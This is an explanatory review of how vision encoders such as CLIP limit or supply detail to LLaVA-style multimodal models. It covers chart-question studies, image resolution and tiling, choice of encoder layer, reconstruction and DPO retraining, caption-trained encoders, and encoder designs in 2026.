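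They report no scores for the model without the picture, so some of the gain may come from learning each dataset's format and usual answers. But when they gave CLIP random weights, the chart training failed to converge. A model that only needed to learn formats and usual answers could have done so even with useless features. The failure is weaker evidence than a score without the picture would be, because random features may contain a good deal of information about a chart in a form that is very hard to train on.

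Liu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the fact that matching by cosine similarity is essentially linear, while a language model can also use nonlinear features. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't isolate this difference. CLIP's matching also depends on the text encoder and the single [CLS] vector, whereas LLaVA uses the patch tokens. A chart with thirty labelled bars contains many separate local facts, so the patch tokens would probably have a large advantage there, whether the method using them is linear or nonlinear.

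### What the retrained encoder adds

The retrained encoder raised the average by 2.8 points with Vicuna and by 4.7 points (from 49.4% to 54.1%) with Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model. With the original encoder, Vicuna scored 3.8 points higher than Phi-3-mini, so the original features must have contained much of what Phi-3-mini missed. The weaker model's larger gain also suggests that retraining mainly made the features easier for a language model to use.

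Results on ChartBench support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues included ChartBench in CLIP's retraining but not in LLaVA's chart training. CLIP's matching score on it rose from 7.4% to 16.2%, but the frozen retrained encoder made LLaVA slightly worse on ChartBench's yes-or-no questions (72.1% against 73.4%) and only slightly better on its numerical ones (27.1% against 26.4%). Improving CLIP's caption matching evidently doesn't help LLaVA much unless LLaVA also trains on that kind of chart.

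Liu and colleagues also tested whether more training on the original features would close the gap. They trained separate LLaVA models on DVQA, which has questions about bar charts, and PlotQA, which has questions about scientific plots, using up to 800,000 samples of each. With the original encoder, accuracy on the easy part of DVQA eventually reached 95%. At 50,000 and 100,000 samples, the retrained encoder led by more than 4 points on PlotQA, 5 on easy DVQA and 6 on hard DVQA. By the end of training, its lead had shrunk to about 1, 1 and 4 points, respectively.

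They also divided the test questions by whether the retrained CLIP had matched the caption correctly. LLaVA did much better on the questions that CLIP got right, and early in training most of the retrained encoder's lead came from these questions. As training continued, the model with the original encoder caught up on them, and both models kept improving on the questions that CLIP had got wrong. One would expect this if retraining had put some facts in a form that LLaVA could learn to use sooner.

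The remaining 4 points on hard DVQA could come from detail that the original encoder had dropped, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the retrained encoder contains more critical information. But the system with the retrained encoder had also seen far more charts, because that encoder had learned from 2 million DVQA samples before LLaVA's training began. Longer training with the original encoder might have closed this 4-point gap as well.

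### Text that is three pixels tall

Image resolution is a much clearer source of strict loss, and the loss occurs before CLIP's encoder runs. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks large images to 336 by 336 pixels, and the patch tokens can't contain any detail that shrinking removes, however good the encoder is.

Suppose a scanned page, padded to a square, measures 2,688 pixels on each side. Shrinking it to 336 pixels turns each 8 by 8 block into a single pixel, so a digit on a chart's axis that was 24 pixels tall and 16 wide is now 3 tall and 2 wide. Because the font and the digit's position on the pixel grid vary on real pages, a 3 and an 8 can look much the same at this size, though six blurred pixels might be enough to tell the ten digits apart if neither varied. Each of CLIP's patches also covers 112 by 112 pixels of the original page, enough for four tightly packed lines of seven such digits.

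Two lines on the chart provide an exact example. Let a red line and a blue line, each two pixels thick, run side by side within one row of blocks. If the resizing takes a plain average, each block turns the same shade of purple whichever line is on top. The question "Which line is higher?" has a definite answer on the page, but the two possible pages now give identical input to the encoder. If both orders are equally common, one full bit of uncertainty remains, and no encoder, projector or language model can remove it. (Resizing methods that weight the pixels unevenly may leave a faint trace of the order.)

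Tiling avoids this loss by cutting the page into crops and encoding each one separately. Keeping every pixel of this page would take 64 crops and 36,864 patch tokens instead of 576. A compromise is to shrink the page to 672 pixels and cut it into four crops, which takes 2,304 tokens and leaves the digit 6 pixels tall and 4 wide. Tiling can't add detail that the scan lacks. It also stops patches in different crops from exchanging information inside the encoder, so if the legend is in one crop and the line in another, only the language model can connect them.

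Higher resolution seems to help most with tasks that depend on fine detail. *OpenVision 2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one of its own encoders in the LLaVA-1.5 setup at 224, 336 and 448 pixels. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.4% and then 65.6% on TextVQA, and from 13.5% to 16.3% and then 18.1% on ChartQA. On GQA, which has general questions about photographs, it rose only from 62.5% to 63.1% at both higher resolutions. The number of tokens also rose, from 256 to 1,024, so the extra pixels may not explain the whole gain. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model that turns text and images into vectors for search. Changing the number of image tokens made a significant difference only on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as document retrieval.

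Even on charts, resolution is only part of the problem. With OpenAI's CLIP at 336 pixels, the LLaVA-1.5 setup scored 13.8% on ChartQA, and Open-LLaVA-Next, a later setup that tiles its images, scored 70.0%. The setups also differ in other ways, so the gap can't all be credited to tiling. In the chart study, extra training alone raised ChartQA accuracy from 18.3% to 53.0% with each chart given as a single 336-pixel image.

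### Taking features from an earlier layer

Another way to change the language model's input, which takes less compute, is to use a different layer of the same encoder. In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate LLaVA-style model on each of CLIP's 24 layers, using a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The table shows some of the results in per cent. CVBench tests counting, spatial relations and depth.

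| Layer | TextVQA | CVBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 72.3 |
| 12 | 16.6 | 41.8 | 80.6 |
| 18 | 31.4 | 47.3 | 84.3 |
| 19 | 18.3 | 45.7 | 81.5 |
| 20 | 32.1 | 47.3 | 84.8 |
| 23 | 33.7 | 44.3 | 84.0 |
| 24 | 30.6 | 46.7 | 83.7 |

Layer 3 contains at least as much information about the picture as layer 23 (apart from a small contribution by the [CLS] vector, which LLaVA drops), yet the model that used layer 3 could hardly read text. The later layers process the features in ways that this projector and small language model can't learn to. The dip at layer 19 can't be a loss of information either, because layer 20 is computed from layer 19 and the model that used layer 20 does well. The dip more likely reflects how hard the layer 19 features were to use, or variation between training runs.

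Using layer 18 instead of layer 23, LLaVA's usual choice, raised CVBench accuracy by 3.0 points. When Chen and colleagues added training data on reading text, counting and spatial relations, that lead fell to 0.8 and then 0.6 points. They infer that the deep layers hold fine detail in a form that takes more data to extract. Run-to-run variation makes the initial lead doubtful, but the added data had a large effect. With layer 23 and the same frozen encoder, it raised accuracy from 44.3% to 53.5%, about three times the gain from switching to layer 18.

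Combining layers 3, 18 and 23 outperformed layer 23 alone on nine of ten benchmarks. TextVQA rose from 33.7% to 37.7%, while CVBench rose by only 0.3 points. Since layer 3 already determines nearly everything in the other two, most of the benefit must come from giving the model the same information in several forms.

### Making CLIP reconstruct its input

Ma, Ge and colleagues, in *GenHancer* (2025), changed CLIP's weights without using captions. They attached a small image generator that has to reconstruct a picture from CLIP's [CLS] vector. In one version, x₁ is a compressed form of the picture, x₀ is random noise, and the generator receives a mixture

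xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

along with the [CLS] vector, and has to predict x₁ − x₀. The less the mixture reveals about the picture, the more the generator depends on CLIP. Ma and colleagues first trained the generator with CLIP frozen, then updated CLIP with LoRA, so that errors in the reconstruction would push it to encode more visual detail.

Giving the generator patch tokens as well improved the pictures, but CLIP improved much less. Even a tenth of the patch tokens had this effect. Ma and colleagues think that patch tokens make reconstruction too easy, so training does little to change CLIP. This fits the view that the patch tokens already contain much of the detail that the [CLS] vector lacks.

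CLIP's average at 336 pixels rose from 20.0% to 29.6% on MMVP-VLM, the caption-matching test built from CLIP-blind pairs. Ma and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 in the usual way with the new encoder. With the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 30.7% on MMVP and from 58.7% to 63.2% on the depth and distance questions of CVBench. Scores on POPE and ScienceQA changed by less than a point.

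The MMVP gain amounts to 9 of 150 pairs. LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP also scored 30.7% when it used the larger, 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and the change of decoding method that Li, Koh and Du tested produced the same gain from the original features. The new encoder's gain therefore doesn't show that the original CLIP had lost the detail needed for those pairs. The new encoder also raised the larger model's score, to 36.7%, but that extra gain could likewise come from new detail or from more readable detail. The experiments that mixed DINOv2 with CLIP had the same ambiguity.

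### Frozen and unfrozen encoders

Training the encoder along with the rest of the model lets errors on the questions change what it encodes. *Cambrian-1* (2024) compared many encoders frozen and unfrozen, and found that the effect of unfreezing varied by encoder and benchmark. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, improved substantially when unfrozen. Training on 5 million instruction samples also narrowed the gap between DINOv2 and CLIP models on most types of question, so differences between encoders partly reflect how much training the models receive afterward.

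In the chart study, unfreezing CLIP raised the average by 0.4 points with Vicuna and lowered it by 0.1 with Phi-3-mini. Retraining the same encoder beforehand with false captions helped far more. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the two methods train CLIP very differently. The contrastive retraining used about 8 million captions and penalised CLIP directly for ignoring a value. LLaVA's chart training used 250,000 samples, and its training signal reached CLIP only through the language model and projector.

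The type of training signal was the subject of Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. They compared ordinary supervised tuning, which raises the probability of a good answer, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which they treat as a form of reinforcement learning. DPO uses a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same question about a picture. If r(y) is the model's probability for answer y divided by the probability that a fixed copy of the starting model gives it, the loss is

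−log σ( β [ log r(y⁺) − log r(y⁻) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly the preference counts. When two answers differ only in a visual detail, such as whether a pushchair is empty, lowering the loss requires the model to use that detail.

Song and colleagues updated every part of their models, including the encoder, with 20,000 examples. With a SigLIP 2 encoder and a language model of 3 billion parameters, DPO beat supervised tuning by 4.2 points on questions about charts and text in images, and by 2.4 on other questions that depend heavily on vision. On questions that depend mostly on knowledge, the difference was marginal. Part of DPO's advantage may come from the rejected answers, which supervised tuning never used. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison could be more even.

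To test whether the encoder itself had improved, the researchers trained encoders with a language model on about 3 million samples, followed by DPO. They then detached and froze each encoder, connected it to a new language model, and compared it with the original encoder under identical training. The average score for OpenAI's CLIP rose from 46.3% to 49.5%. Its scores rose by 2.7 points on charts and text, and by 5.6 points on vision-centred questions, which include MMVP.

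This is good evidence that CLIP's original weights are not the best ones for a multimodal model, because only the encoder's weights differed in the final comparison. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. For SigLIP 2, supervised training with a language model raised the average from 52.4% to 54.6%, and replacing the final supervised tuning with DPO added another point. The study has no corresponding supervised result for CLIP. It also does not test whether the original encoder would have caught up with more training of the new language model, which received only 737,000 instruction samples.

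### Encoders trained to write captions

Some newer encoders have returned to the method that Radford and colleagues abandoned as too slow, predicting captions word by word. For a picture with patches v and a caption with words t₁ to t_L, the training loss is

−Σₖ log P(tₖ | v, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

This should penalize an encoder more for losing details than CLIP's loss does. If a caption mentions a mug "to the left of" a plate and the model can't determine which side the mug is on, it gives "left" a probability of about a half and incurs a loss of about log 2, whatever other pictures are in the batch. But this only helps with details that the captions mention.

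In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder called GenLIP with this loss alone. A single network processed the patches and predicted the caption, and they then removed the parts that handle text. The table compares GenLIP with OpenAI's CLIP in three LLaVA-type setups. Both encoders produce the same number of patches per image or crop.

| Setup | ChartQA, CLIP | ChartQA, GenLIP | DocVQA, CLIP | DocVQA, GenLIP |
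|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, 1.5B language model | 24.8 | 40.8 | 38.9 | 51.9 |
| Frozen encoder, 7B language model | 36.6 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 66.3 |
| Unfrozen encoder, tiled images | 75.2 | 79.3 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

With frozen encoders, GenLIP leads CLIP by 16 to 19 points on charts. With unfrozen encoders and tiled images, the lead falls to 4 points and CLIP's score doubles, though GenLIP still leads by almost 9 points on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents. This setup may differ from the frozen ones in other ways too, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from unfreezing.

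The frozen comparison also puts CLIP at a disadvantage. Fang and colleagues took features from each encoder's last layer, where CLIP's patch tokens had no effect on its training loss. GenLIP also received slightly larger images, at 384 pixels instead of 336. A fairer test of the loss compared GenLIP with a contrastive SigLIP encoder trained on the same 2 billion samples. GenLIP led by 2.8 points on average and by 8.9 on ChartQA.

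OpenVision 2 also learns from captions alone, but it uses a separate text decoder that sees only about a third of the visual tokens. Its predecessor, OpenVision, combined a caption loss with a contrastive one. Liu, Li and colleagues compared both models with OpenAI's CLIP at 336 pixels.

| Encoder | LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5, ChartQA | Open-LLaVA-Next, TextVQA | Open-LLaVA-Next, ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
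| OpenAI CLIP | 59.1 | 13.8 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| OpenVision | 61.2 | 15.7 | 68.3 | 68.0 |
| OpenVision 2 | 63.0 | 14.5 | 68.9 | 62.3 |

OpenVision 2 is ahead of CLIP on both tests in the LLaVA-1.5 setup, but CLIP is ahead on both in the newer setup, by nearly 8 points on charts. The reversal shows how much such a ranking depends on the training and image processing around the encoder. The LLaVA-1.5 results alone therefore don't establish that CLIP loses text that OpenVision 2 keeps.

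### What models do in 2026

Leading developers no longer agree on whether to start from a pretrained encoder. According to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), Muse Glimmer still uses a frozen encoder, as LLaVA did. Kimi K3's encoder is trained from scratch together with the language model. Recent models from Google's Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab have no separate encoder and feed patches of pixels directly into the main network. Other developers continue to train a pretrained encoder. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, starts with the encoder from Gemma 4 and updates it, which Schechter Vera and colleagues found critical for quality.

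Since published models differ in too many ways to compare directly, Brown and colleagues trained their own from scratch on data from the same sources. They counted the computation used to pretrain an encoder as part of each model's budget. When pretraining took up to 15% of the budget, four types of pretrained encoder, including a CLIP-type one, did about as well as an encoder trained only alongside the language model. When it took 60%, they did clearly worse. Longer pretraining made the encoders better at classifying ImageNet pictures but didn't improve the multimodal models' answers to questions.

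In the version without an encoder, a single linear layer passes each patch of pixels to the main network, so almost all the information in the resized picture can reach it. That version still answered visual questions less accurately than the version with an encoder, even after Brown and colleagues enlarged the main network by as many parameters as the encoder had. The gap was widest on charts and text in images.
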